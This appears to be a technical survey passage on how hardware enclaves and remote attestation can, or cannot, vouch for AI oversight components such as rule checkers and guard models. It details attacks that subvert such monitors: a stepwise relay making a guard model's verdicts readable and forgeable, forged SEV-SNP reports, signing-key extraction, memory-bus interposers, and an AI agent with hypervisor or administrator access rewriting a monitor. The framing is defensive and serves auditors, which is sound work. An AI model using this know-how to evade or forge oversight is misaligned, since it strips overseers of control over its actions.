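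Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) defines a standard format for evidence of what a device is running, the PSA attestation token. The token contains the verifier's random number, the device's identity, its lifecycle stage (such as in production or under repair), and the hash and signer of each firmware component. Trusted Firmware-M, the common open-source firmware for the secure side of Cortex-M chips, can produce these tokens. The chip maker or device maker installs the token-signing key during manufacture.

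OP-TEE has an optional attestation service that can hash a trusted application, its code in memory, or the memory of OP-TEE itself. The service generates a signing key on first use and keeps it in secure storage. No manufacturer issues a certificate for this key, so somebody has to record the public key while the device is known to be genuine, perhaps at the factory, and pass it to the auditor.

On Android phones, the secure hardware can give an app a certificate that describes a key, the phone's boot state and its security patch level. The certificate chain leads to a Google root certificate. The certificate shows whether the key is in secure hardware, but it does not include the hash of a trusted application chosen by an auditor. Samsung has a related scheme for its own phones.

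| Scheme | What it measures | Who controls the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| PSA attestation token | Firmware components | Chip or device maker installs it |
| OP-TEE's attestation service | Trusted applications or OP-TEE itself | The device generates it, without a maker's certificate |
| Android key attestation | Startup state and updates, for a particular key | The phone's secure hardware holds it; Google certifies it |

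Shepherd and colleagues designed a research protocol in which two devices attest to each other. According to Ménétrey and colleagues, a component in each device's secure world measures the operating system and trusted applications, and the devices exchange signed evidence while they agree on an encryption key. A robot could use this to accept commands only from a genuine rule checker, and the checker could confirm that the robot has not changed its own software.

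TrustZone provides weaker evidence than SGX or SEV-SNP when an auditor doesn't trust the device's maker, because of who controls the keys. Intel and AMD are normally independent of the company that runs the monitor. But a robot maker that installs its own attestation keys could keep a copy of one and sign evidence for a rule checker that does not exist. An auditor would need another party, such as the chip maker, to install and certify the keys.

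### What a valid report proves about oversight logic

A valid report from SGX or SEV-SNP shows that a genuine processor, with a specific firmware version, loaded specific code. It also shows that some code in the TEE chose the data in the report, such as the hash of a public key. An auditor therefore doesn't have to rely only on the operator's word about which monitor is running, provided the report is genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious host could forge SEV-SNP reports, and other attackers have stolen attestation keys through the memory bus.

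An attestation report identifies the code that is running but does not show that the code is correct. If the rule list omits a dangerous command, the measurement will still match the faulty list. With closed-source software, an auditor can confirm that a particular file is running but must rely on the developer's description of what it does.

A report also does not show that the code is still uncompromised. If an attacker exploits a bug in the classifier on Tuesday, Wednesday's report will contain the same measurement as Monday's. Asad and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks in before the first report can even make the TEE include the attacker's own key in it. Frequent attestation does not solve this. Regular restarts help somewhat because they return the monitor to its measured state, but the same attack may work again.

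A report also cannot show that the AI system's actions go through the monitor. An operator could run the agreed rule checker on one server, present valid evidence every hour, and let the AI system act through tools that don't require the checker's signature, so the auditor has to check the tools as well. A report cannot show that there is only one copy of the monitor, either. If the checker suspends an agent after ten refused requests, an operator with five copies could spread the agent's requests among them and get up to 45 refusals without a suspension. A verifier can prevent this by releasing the key to one copy at a time and recording which copy has it.

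Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI agents in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. Evidence about an agent's technical state does not establish whether its permissions are appropriate, who is responsible for its actions or whether anyone can still intervene. They recommend treating attestation as one input into governance. The paper mainly addresses a more basic problem, which is that the evidence may come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection.

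### Tying the evidence to a connection

Most monitors communicate over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In the handshake that opens a TLS connection, the client and server agree on keys, and the server normally proves its name with a certificate. Attested TLS adds evidence about the server's software. Ideally, this confirms that the client is sending its data to the right program in a genuine TEE.

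*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes an early design for SGX that puts the attestation evidence inside the TLS certificate, so developers do not have to change their TLS software. It also warns of relay attacks, in which a compromised server presents evidence that describes another machine.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's design for attested TLS and a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns which software the server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker on the network can divert the connection to another machine running the same software. If the attacker has physical access to that machine, they can try to extract the client's data.

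The second paper is about relay attacks, in which the client accepts evidence from a genuine TEE but shares its encryption keys with the attacker's machine, which may not have a TEE. The paper's findings led to the security advisory CVE-2026-33697. Press coverage has sometimes conflated the two papers, as in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.

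*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, a set of slides on the second paper by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), lists seven ways to connect evidence with a TLS handshake. Each puts a different value into the field that the TEE can fill in itself. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol on the assumption that the encryption itself is unbreakable.

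| Method | Value in the evidence | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's AI system |
| 2 | A separate random number for attestation | |
| 3 | An "early exporter", derived from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
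| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | An earlier version of the IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. Method 1 fails most simply. Suppose a company sends conversations to the guard model for review:

1. The company's client connects to the attacker, who poses as the guard model, and sends its random number.
2. The attacker opens his own connection to the real guard model and passes on the same number.
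3. The real guard model returns genuine evidence that contains the number.
4. The attacker forwards the evidence. The client accepts it and sends its conversations to the attacker, who can read them and answer "allow" every time.

Meta had adopted method 1 to fix an earlier flaw that Trail of Bits had found. Meta's evidence had contained no fresh value from the client, so someone with a stolen TLS key could reuse old evidence indefinitely. Adding the client's random number prevented this, but an attacker could still relay new evidence.

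Methods 4 and 6 are harder to attack because the evidence contains the server's public key, and an attacker needs the matching private key to complete the handshake with the client. An attacker who obtains that private key can combine it with evidence from the real server and pose as that server from any machine.

The underlying problem is that, in these designs, the server sends its evidence too early to include a value that depends on the key protecting the client's application data. TLS derives several keys in turn, and that key depends on the handshake up to the server's last message, which comes after the evidence. According to the slides, attestation during the handshake can cover at most the key that protects the client's handshake messages.

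Sardar's (2026) slides for an IETF hackathon, *Intra-handshake.fail*, advertise the attack with the words "No physical access required!" This is true of method 1, where the attacker only has to forward messages. But the advisory is about Cocos AI, which used method 6, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) calls the attack "relay attacks via extracted ephemeral TLS keys". The entry rates the attack's severity at 7.5 out of 10, but it also rates its complexity as high and assumes that the attacker already has some access to the machine.

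Researchers disagree about how an attacker could get the key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for certifying which organisation a TEE belongs to, argues that only a physical attack could leak the key if the binding is strong and the paper's assumptions about the software hold. Sardar and colleagues say an attacker could also exploit a bug in the monitor's code, a key that someone outside the TEE supplied, or poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this broke an attested TLS product.

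An attacker who can read the rule checker's TLS key from its memory may also be able to read its signing key, which might be the greater worry. The relay does more damage to the guard model, because clients send it confidential conversations and act on its answers. With one leaked key, an attacker could impersonate the model from outside the TEE for as long as the key stays in use.

Sardar and colleagues also compare the score of 7.5 with lower ones for hardware attacks, such as 5.3 for BadRAM, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence because different organisations assigned the scores, and two of the listed attacks have no score because the manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope. The number of affected products is better evidence for this conclusion.

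| Product | Response up to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Published an advisory in March and two more, both critical, in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived on 22 July |
| IETF draft on TLS attestation | Its authors withdrew it on 23 July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on 29 July; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
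| Privasys | Published advisories on 3 September and moved attestation to after the handshake the next day |
| Meta's AI system | Updated its specification; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

One of the August advisories for Cocos AI concerns a simpler mistake. On SEV-SNP, the software could accept evidence whose REPORT_DATA field was empty or missing, which left the verifier unable to link the evidence to the connection.

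**Replies and fixes.** The security company Anjuna accepts the finding but disputes some of the headlines. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in one way of connecting evidence to a network session and does not affect the hardware that attestation relies on. He recommends that a TEE attest before receiving its secrets, which is how Anjuna's own product works. His distinction is correct, but sound hardware does not protect a client that sends its data to the wrong machine.

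OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no complete workaround for the original Cocos AI flaw. Up-to-date firmware and strict checks on every field of the attestation report reduce the risk, as does having both sides attest and present certificates from a recognised authority.

Sardar and colleagues urge developers to postpone attestation until after the handshake. By then, the client and server share a secret that depends on the whole handshake. Both can derive a value from this secret, and the server includes that value in its evidence. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the real guard model, each with a different secret. The guard model's evidence contains the value for its connection with the attacker, which does not match the client's value, so the client rejects the evidence. The client can also repeat the check later without reconnecting.

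Another proposal, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), keeps the server's ordinary certificate and adds attestation evidence that the server's key material for the current connection came from inside the TEE. The certificate and the evidence must then refer to the same endpoint. *Separate but Together* (2025), which Sardar co-wrote, also uses both and is designed so that one can fail without undermining the other.

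An ordinary certificate protects against outsiders who try to divert a connection, but less against an operator who can install it on any of his machines. *TEE Anchor* addresses diversion by certifying which organisation a machine belongs to, but this is little help when the organisation itself is being checked. In that case, the guard model should also sign each verdict, together with a hash of the conversation, using a key that the auditor released to it after attestation. An attacker who relays the connection may still read the conversation, but he cannot change "block" to "allow" without that key.

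## Attacks by a host that controls the software

A hostile host may read or change what is inside a TEE. Reading usually does less harm to oversight. An operator who learns the rule checker's list of forbidden commands can search for a harmful command that the list omits, but the checker still refuses everything on it. Changing the list or overwriting a verdict lets the operator get any command approved. A forged attestation report does as much damage, because the auditor may then send the signing key to a program that the operator wrote.

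Signing keys are an exception to this ranking, because a leaked key is enough to forge the rule checker's approvals.

SEV-SNP has recently been the target of the most attacks of this kind. Researchers published seven between October 2025 and November 2026. None needs physical access, and five lead to the same result. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST* that the AMD secure processor keeps a record for each confidential virtual machine, containing the launch measurement and the policy, which includes the debug setting. Encryption and the reverse map table (RMP) protect this record.

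An attacker who gets past this protection can turn on debug mode in a virtual machine whose owner had turned it off. The AMD secure processor will then decrypt or rewrite that machine's memory on request. The attacker can also replace the measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, and AMD's hardware will sign the false report.

### SEV-SNP: faulty set-up of the RMP

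The RMP sits in ordinary memory, and its own entries keep the hypervisor from writing to it. Those entries do not exist yet while the AMD secure processor is filling in the table, so AMD used a temporary protection to keep the main cores out. *RMPocalypse* showed that this protection had a gap. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker needs only a single write to the table.

With that write, a malicious hypervisor could turn on debug mode, fake attestation and inject code. *RMPocalypse* reports that the attack works on all processors that support SEV-SNP, which covers AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations. AMD released fixes in October 2025. Microsoft said it was working on fixes for its Azure machines, and the server maker Supermicro said that affected boards needed new firmware.

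Fabricked, published in April 2026, interferes with the same set-up in a different way. The Infinity Fabric is a network inside an EPYC processor that carries requests between the cores, the memory and devices such as graphics cards. The board firmware (BIOS or UEFI) sets some of the network's routes when the machine starts. AMD does not trust this firmware, so the AMD secure processor is supposed to check the routes before it enables SEV-SNP.

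Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, found that malicious board firmware could still change the routes to devices, and that those routes took precedence over the routes to memory. The AMD secure processor's writes to the RMP were then misrouted without causing an error. The RMP's memory starts out filled with zeros, and the parts left at zero did not block the hypervisor. The attacker could read and write the virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100 per cent.

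AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists only a loss of integrity, although the researchers also read protected memory. The bulletin mentions "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, so the list of fixes is a better guide for operators of older EPYC machines.

The Mior attack followed in November 2026. The attacker again misdirects the AMD secure processor's writes during set-up, this time to the memory of a graphics card or similar device that the attacker controls. The researchers think the processor reads the values back to check them, and the device can return what it received. *Mior* (2026) explains that the machine therefore passes the start-up checks while critical protections remain unset.

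The ETH Zurich team turned on debug mode in a protected virtual machine and read and wrote its memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a separate test, the team made a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops a hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

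All 1,000 attempts ran on one EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip, so they show that the attack is reliable on that machine but not how many others it affects. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable but could not test them because it could not change the board firmware on those machines. It also says that Mior is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked, so the Fabricked fix does not prevent it.

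RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior all corrupt the RMP before any confidential virtual machine starts. To use these attacks, an AI agent that breaks into the hypervisor while the monitor is running would have to restart the machine, and for Fabricked and Mior it would also have to change the board firmware. The restart would interrupt the monitor and force it to attest again. A company that owns the server can avoid this by preparing the machine before the auditor's first check.

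### SEV-SNP: misdirecting the AMD secure processor

BREAKFAST works after set-up. The hypervisor cannot write directly to certain control units on the chip, but the AMD secure processor can, and it also moves and encrypts memory pages for the hypervisor. Giersfeld and colleagues made a control unit's addresses overlap with ordinary memory and then requested such an operation. The secure processor treated the address as memory, but the Infinity Fabric delivered the write, which carried the highest privilege on the chip, to the control unit. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack because it makes a trusted component use its privileges against the system it protects.

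With this access, the researchers switched off a check that keeps devices out of confidential memory, then forged attestation and turned on debug mode on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds, always succeeded and required no knowledge of the software inside the virtual machine. An intruder who controls the hypervisor could therefore use it on a monitor that has already passed attestation. AMD (2026) covered the two underlying flaws in a May bulletin and gave one a severity score of 8.5, listing loss of both confidentiality and integrity.

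In June 2026, the same research group published *Staleus*, which exploits a mismatch between memory and the processor's caches. Normally, when the AMD secure processor reads memory, it gets the latest value even if a main core has not yet written it back from its cache. *Staleus* shows that the hypervisor could turn this coordination off. The secure processor then worked with old data, and old cache contents could overwrite what it had just written. The researchers used this to change a virtual machine's protected record and turn on debug mode, on an EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5).

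AMD and the researchers disagree about how practical and how severe Staleus is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says the attack depends on precise timing and could cause a loss of integrity, and scores it at 4.0. The researchers claim certain success and full read and write access. Both could be right about the timing, since a hypervisor decides when virtual machines run and may be able to create the timing the attack needs. An auditor should assume the attack gives full read and write access, because the researchers tested it on two processors.

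Severity scores are a poor guide to how much a flaw threatens oversight. AMD gave 4.0 to Staleus, 5.9 to Fabricked and 8.5 to one of the BREAKFAST flaws, yet all three attacks let the host rewrite a monitor while it runs. RMPocalypse, which has a score of 6.0, also lets the host do this.

### SEV-SNP: faults and leaks inside the core

The StackWarp attack corrupts a virtual machine's computation without directly reading or writing its memory. Programs keep return addresses and temporary values in an area called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position. AMD processors have a circuit that speeds up changes to this pointer. In *StackWarp*, published in January 2026, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found that the host could disturb this circuit.

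StackWarp, an attack on AMD's protected virtual machines, requires hyperthreading, in which two programs share one core. While the virtual machine runs on one half of the core, the malicious host runs on the other and uses an undocumented control setting to shift the virtual machine's stack pointer. AMD had assumed that the host could not alter a protected machine's registers, but this setting lets it do so. According to The Hacker News, StackWarp affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, and researchers used it to bypass password checks and run their own code in the virtual machine's kernel.

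They also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA signing key from a single faulty signature. This is especially serious for the rule checker, which produces signatures on request. An attacker who corrupts one of its signatures can recover the secret key and use it to forge verdicts.

Zhang advises operators to install the updates and to consider turning off hyperthreading for virtual machines with high integrity requirements. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists microcode released on 14 July 2025 for the EPYC 9004 and 9005 series, six months before publication.

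Skyfall is a transient-execution attack that leaks a virtual machine's data but does not change it. To save time, processors run some instructions before they know whether the program may use the results. They discard forbidden results, but an attacker can measure the traces left behind. *SKYFALL* extends a group of transient-execution flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. AMD processors use a short code based on the data's address to guess where the data sits in the cache, and two unrelated addresses can have the same code. An attacker can exploit this overlap to learn the virtual machine's data.

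AMD's earlier fixes did not clear the cache in every situation. When a hypervisor deliberately made a virtual machine fail to start, part of that machine's saved state stayed in the cache. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use SEV-Step, a tool for running a virtual machine one step at a time, but their test is less direct evidence than an attack on an unmodified monitor would be.

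An operator with a stolen disk key could read the guard model's weights and its log of past conversations. He could also replace the weights unless an integrity check such as dm-verity covers the disk.

SEV-SNP's memory encryption can also leak information. It encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and the hypervisor can have the AMD secure processor move pages between addresses. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) combined these properties to test guesses about the contents of protected memory. On processors that support it, ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext.

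AMD leaves other leaks to programmers. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* excludes from the company's threat model a set of attacks that use the processor's controls for sharing cache and memory bandwidth. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to another side-channel paper, recommends code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Developers can write a signing routine this way. This is harder to do for a language model, because it looks up each word of a conversation in large tables, and the pattern of lookups may depend on the text.

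### AMD's fixes

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Processors | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and board firmware | Shown on Zen 5; fixes also for Zen 3 and 4 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, board firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Shown on one Zen 5 chip | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
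| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | Updates listed in the May 2026 bulletin |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Zen 1 to 5 | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC servers | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The dates are for AMD's server processors, and fixes for some embedded versions come later. Most are the dates when AMD released a fix to server makers. Each maker then has to build the fix into firmware for its own boards, and the operator has to install it. This process began more than four months before Fabricked was published. For Mior, AMD planned to deliver the platform firmware a month after the attack became public.

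Linux distributions can also deliver some of the fixes, but not necessarily sooner. Debian's *CVE-2025-0033* lists both stable releases as vulnerable to RMPocalypse, while the testing and development versions have a fixed package dated November 2026. A server running a stable release may have the fix anyway if its operator installed new board firmware.

An auditor can exclude unpatched machines by requiring a minimum firmware version. AMD lists the required values for Fabricked but gives none in its Staleus bulletin, although the same server firmware releases fixed both.

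Requiring a minimum version does not help before a fix exists. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the first server firmware with a fix came out in late November. During those months, a server with the latest updates could have produced a false report that passed every check the auditor made.

### SGX

Most of the well-known attacks on SGX between 2015 and 2023 leaked data. The earliest did not need a flaw in the processor. In 2015, Xu, Cui and Peinado used page faults that a hostile kernel deliberately triggers to reconstruct text documents and image outlines from supposedly protected programs.

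A hostile kernel can track which memory pages a program uses, even when the program's data is encrypted. If the rule checker keeps its rules for file commands on one page and those for payments on another, the kernel can detect which rules each command triggers. This leak remains on current processors. Developers can write code that touches the same pages for every input, and the AEX-Notify extension helps an enclave respond to suspicious interruptions, but neither protection is automatic.

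Later attacks exploited flaws in the processors themselves.

| Attack | Assumption that failed | Result | Main SGX processors affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | A blocked read reveals nothing | Read enclave memory | Early client processors | Microcode, then new hardware |
| Plundervolt, 2019 | The kernel's voltage settings do not affect correctness | Caused wrong results and exposed keys | Client processors | Microcode and firmware that lock the setting |
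| Load Value Injection, 2020 | An enclave uses only its own data while running ahead | Made enclaves leak secrets | Mainly client processors | Changes to enclave code, then new hardware |
| ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | The interrupt controller does not return leftover data | Read enclave data | Includes third-generation Xeon Scalable | Microcode |
| Downfall, 2023 | Instructions that collect scattered data do not expose old register contents | Leaked keys and other data | Client processors and third-generation Xeon Scalable | Microcode |

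Only Plundervolt directly changed an enclave's computation. An attacker with administrator rights could make a multiplication give the wrong answer by lowering the processor's voltage at the right moment. Such a fault could corrupt the classifier's score or reveal a signing key, as with StackWarp. Intel's fix lets operators lock the voltage setting, and the attestation shows whether it is locked.

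But some of the leaks also affected integrity. Foreshadow extracted an attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave, and SGAxe did the same in 2020 on a machine with the latest updates. The real enclaves might still be running correctly, but an auditor could no longer tell their reports from forged ones. Intel had to replace the compromised keys as well as repair the processors.

The fixes can also slow programs down. For Load Value Injection, developers had to add instructions that stop speculative execution at vulnerable points, and the researchers measured slowdowns of 2 to 19 times. The rule checker could still run fast enough, since it does little computation for each command, but a classifier in frequent use might not.

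Moving to servers did not end the problem, as ÆPIC Leak and Downfall both affected third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, the first processors for large servers to support SGX. Downfall does not affect the fourth generation or later, but newer processors have had other flaws. In August 2025, Intel disclosed two in some Xeon 6 processors that use SGX or TDX: an out-of-bounds write in the memory system and a faulty security check in the memory configuration.

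Intel classed both Xeon 6 flaws as ways for a privileged user to gain further privileges, and released microcode to fix them. This category covers more than leaks, so an auditor should treat an unpatched Xeon 6 as a possible risk to the monitor's verdicts as well as its secrets.

### TrustZone

Attackers usually enter TrustZone's secure world by exploiting its software. A compromised normal-world kernel can send malformed requests to a trusted application, which may cause it to write outside its own memory or reveal data. From there, the attacker can use a flaw in the trusted operating system to reach the rule checker.

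In 2020, Cerdeira, Santos, Fonseca and Pinto published a systematic study of the secure-world systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, which then maintained OP-TEE. They found serious flaws in trusted applications and trusted operating systems. They also found that defences ordinary operating systems had used for years were weak or missing, such as placing programs at random addresses to make memory bugs harder to exploit. Some makers have since improved their devices.

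Software in the secure world can also endanger the normal world. Some secure-world systems let trusted applications map normal-world memory to exchange large amounts of data with Linux. An attacker who takes over such an application may therefore be able to take over Linux as well, so installing a monitor in the secure world can create a new way to attack the system it monitors.

In 2024, Busch, Mao and Payer traced a common mistake to the GlobalPlatform programming interface, which many trusted applications use. A request from Linux can contain either a plain number or the address of a block of memory, and the interface leaves the developer to check which one has arrived. If the rule checker omits this check, an attacker can send a number where the checker expects an address and make it read or write at a location the attacker chooses.

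More recent flaws do not always give the attacker control of the secure world. In 2025, the OP-TEE project disclosed a flaw that let a malicious helper program in the normal world crash certain trusted applications by returning unexpected errors from storage. The harm went beyond denial of service because one of the affected applications was a software TPM. When it restarted, it lost its record of what software the device had started, and an attacker could then supply false measurements.

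A rule checker that keeps its count of refused requests only in memory could fail in the same way, since each crash would reset the count. It should store the count where the normal world cannot roll it back, and refuse commands if it cannot read the count after a restart.

Fixes take longer to reach phones and industrial controllers than servers because more companies are involved. The chip maker or the supplier of the trusted operating system may have to pass a fix to the device maker, which tests it, signs it and sends it to customers. A phone from a large manufacturer may get the fix within months, but an industrial controller may never get it.

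Even an updated device may accept an old, vulnerable trusted application. The old copy still has a valid signature from the maker, so an attacker who controls Linux can load it instead of the repaired one. To prevent this, the device must keep a minimum version number in storage that Linux cannot change. Another 2024 study by Busch and colleagues found that Android phone makers rarely used this protection. A device used for oversight must reject old versions of all its trusted applications, since an attacker could use any one of them to reach the trusted operating system and then the monitor.

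### Whether counts of flaws are a fair comparison

SEV-SNP has the longest list of recent attacks, but much of the difference may come from where researchers have looked. ETH Zurich researchers worked on six of the seven attacks published between October 2025 and November 2026. Several exploit the network inside the chip. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* treats these as a single class, so finding the first made it easier to know where to look for the next.

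AMD's openness also made flaws easier to find. Schlüter and colleagues had documentation and open-source code to work from when studying AMD. They also wanted to study Intel's equivalent check of the routes inside the chip, but judged this infeasible because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. A company that publishes its designs may therefore have more known flaws than one that doesn't, even if its products are no less secure.

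However, part of the difference between AMD and Intel comes from their designs. AMD lets board makers set some of the routes and checks the result afterwards, while Intel supplies signed code to set them. AMD also relies on a separate secure processor that shares memory with the main cores. *Staleus* states that the attack does not apply to Intel TDX or Arm CCA, because neither has such a processor at the root of its security.

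The totals also depend on what vendors count. AMD assigned two entries to BREAKFAST and one to RMPocalypse. A February 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026) includes further SEV-SNP flaws with a score of only 1.8. One of them could let a host discard some of the data that devices write to a virtual machine's memory. Leaks that AMD considers out of scope get no entry. Arm cannot provide a complete count for TrustZone because the flaws are spread across the products of many chip makers, software suppliers and phone companies. Some of their trusted applications have probably never had an outside review.

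Since October 2025, five attacks on SEV-SNP have allowed a malicious host to rewrite a protected virtual machine, and four of them also let it forge attestation reports. SGX's best-known flaws mainly leaked data, but attackers could also forge reports with stolen attestation keys. On TrustZone, an attacker who takes over the trusted operating system can change any monitor that runs on it.

On current evidence, SGX on a recent, fully updated Xeon has a better record than SEV-SNP against a hostile operator who attacks only through software. This advantage is uncertain because the team that found most of the AMD flaws could not examine Intel's equivalent.

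## Attacks through the memory bus

The memory bus is the set of electrical lines that carry data between the processor and the memory modules. On a server, the modules sit in sockets, so anyone who opens the case can replace a module or insert an interposer between it and its socket. SGX has a better record than SEV-SNP against a hostile host, but that advantage does not extend to these attacks. Neither server SGX nor SEV-SNP guarantees freshness against someone with physical access to the memory, so an attacker can replace current data with an older copy.

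### What encryption leaves open

Both technologies always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the bus can tell when a value at that address repeats. Suppose the guard model stores its verdict, "allow" or "block", at a fixed address. An attacker can send it a harmless request and then an obviously harmful one, note the ciphertext that each verdict produces, and use the two to read every later verdict.

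Signing routines often work through the key a few bits at a time, and each step uses one of a small set of values. An attacker who knows the ciphertext of each value can follow the steps and reconstruct the key, even though the key is random and nobody could guess it whole. Code that takes the same time for every key does not prevent this, because the leak comes from the stored values, not the timing.

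The lack of freshness helps an attacker who can also interfere with the traffic. Suppose the auditor adds a command to the rule checker's list of forbidden commands. If the attacker prevents the new entry from reaching memory, the old contents stay there and still decrypt correctly. Once the entry has left the processor's cache, the checker reads the old list and approves the command.

The encryption also does not hide which memory addresses a program uses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an early attack on SGX that exploited this. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), a survey, reports that the attackers recovered English words users had looked up in a dictionary program inside an enclave. A guard model's word lookups may leak parts of a conversation in the same way.

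That early attack seemed out of reach for most people. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but later teams did more with far less money.

### BadRAM

Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's capacity to the computer. In the 2024 BadRAM attack, researchers made this chip report too large a capacity, so that two addresses led to the same place in memory. A hostile host could then use the second address to copy encrypted data and put it back later.

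On SEV-SNP, the researchers used this to give a modified virtual machine a valid attestation report, so an auditor would have seen the measurement of the agreed monitor. The attack failed on server SGX, where trusted firmware already searched for duplicate addresses at startup. AMD addressed the problem in the bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, and SEV-SNP reports can now show whether the machine has run a similar check.

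BadRAM usually required someone to handle the memory module once. In August 2026, researchers from the universities of Birmingham and Durham showed that software can rewrite the chip on some consumer modules. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reports that an attacker with administrator rights could read data from isolated areas of Windows 11 and shut down antivirus and monitoring software. The researchers automated the whole attack, including the required restart.

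That work was on Windows, so it does not show that SGX or SEV-SNP would fail in the same way. It does matter for a monitor on an ordinary workstation, where an AI agent that gains administrator rights can run a script even though it cannot insert an interposer.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Checking for duplicate addresses at startup works only if the memory behaves the same way afterwards. Battering RAM, published in October 2025, uses an active interposer, which can alter traffic. It behaves normally during startup and passes the checks. According to The Hacker News (2025), it then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros.

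The test-equipment company Keysight (2025) describes what the team did on each platform:

- **Server SGX.** The researchers recorded ciphertext from a trusted enclave and replayed it into an enclave of their own, which could then read the data. This is possible because server SGX uses one memory key for all enclaves.
- **SEV-SNP.** Each virtual machine has its own key, so the researchers attacked attestation instead. They recorded the encrypted launch digest of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting. The AMD secure processor then vouched for the malicious machine.

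The attack on SGX exposes the rule checker's signing key directly. The attack on SEV-SNP deceives the auditor into sending the same key to a program the operator wrote.

WireTap, from the same month, uses a passive interposer, which only records memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built one from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They matched ciphertexts to known values and extracted an SGX attestation key. Anyone who holds that key can sign a report for any enclave, including one that doesn't exist.

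Both attacks targeted machines with DDR4 memory. DDR5, the newer standard, sends commands to the modules differently, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical, but attackers have still eavesdropped on the memory bus.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5 in October 2025, again for less than $1,000. They tested fifth-generation Xeon and Zen 5 EPYC processors. The attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, by the security writer Schneier (2025), says the attack takes three minutes. Neither the kernel requirement nor the time needed would stop an operator who owns the server.

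The Xeon machine had all of Intel's updates and counted as fully trusted. The team needed only a single signing operation to extract the key that Intel's provisioning enclave uses to certify attestation keys. With this key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on a computer without a TEE.

The result on SEV-SNP was narrower. The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The team does not report extracting the key that AMD's hardware uses to sign attestation reports. But a rule checker that signs its approvals with OpenSSL would be open to the same attack, and an operator who extracted its key could forge approvals without a false attestation report.

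The Zen 5 machine had ciphertext hiding, but that feature restricts only the hypervisor, and an interposer reads the encrypted data on its way to the memory module.

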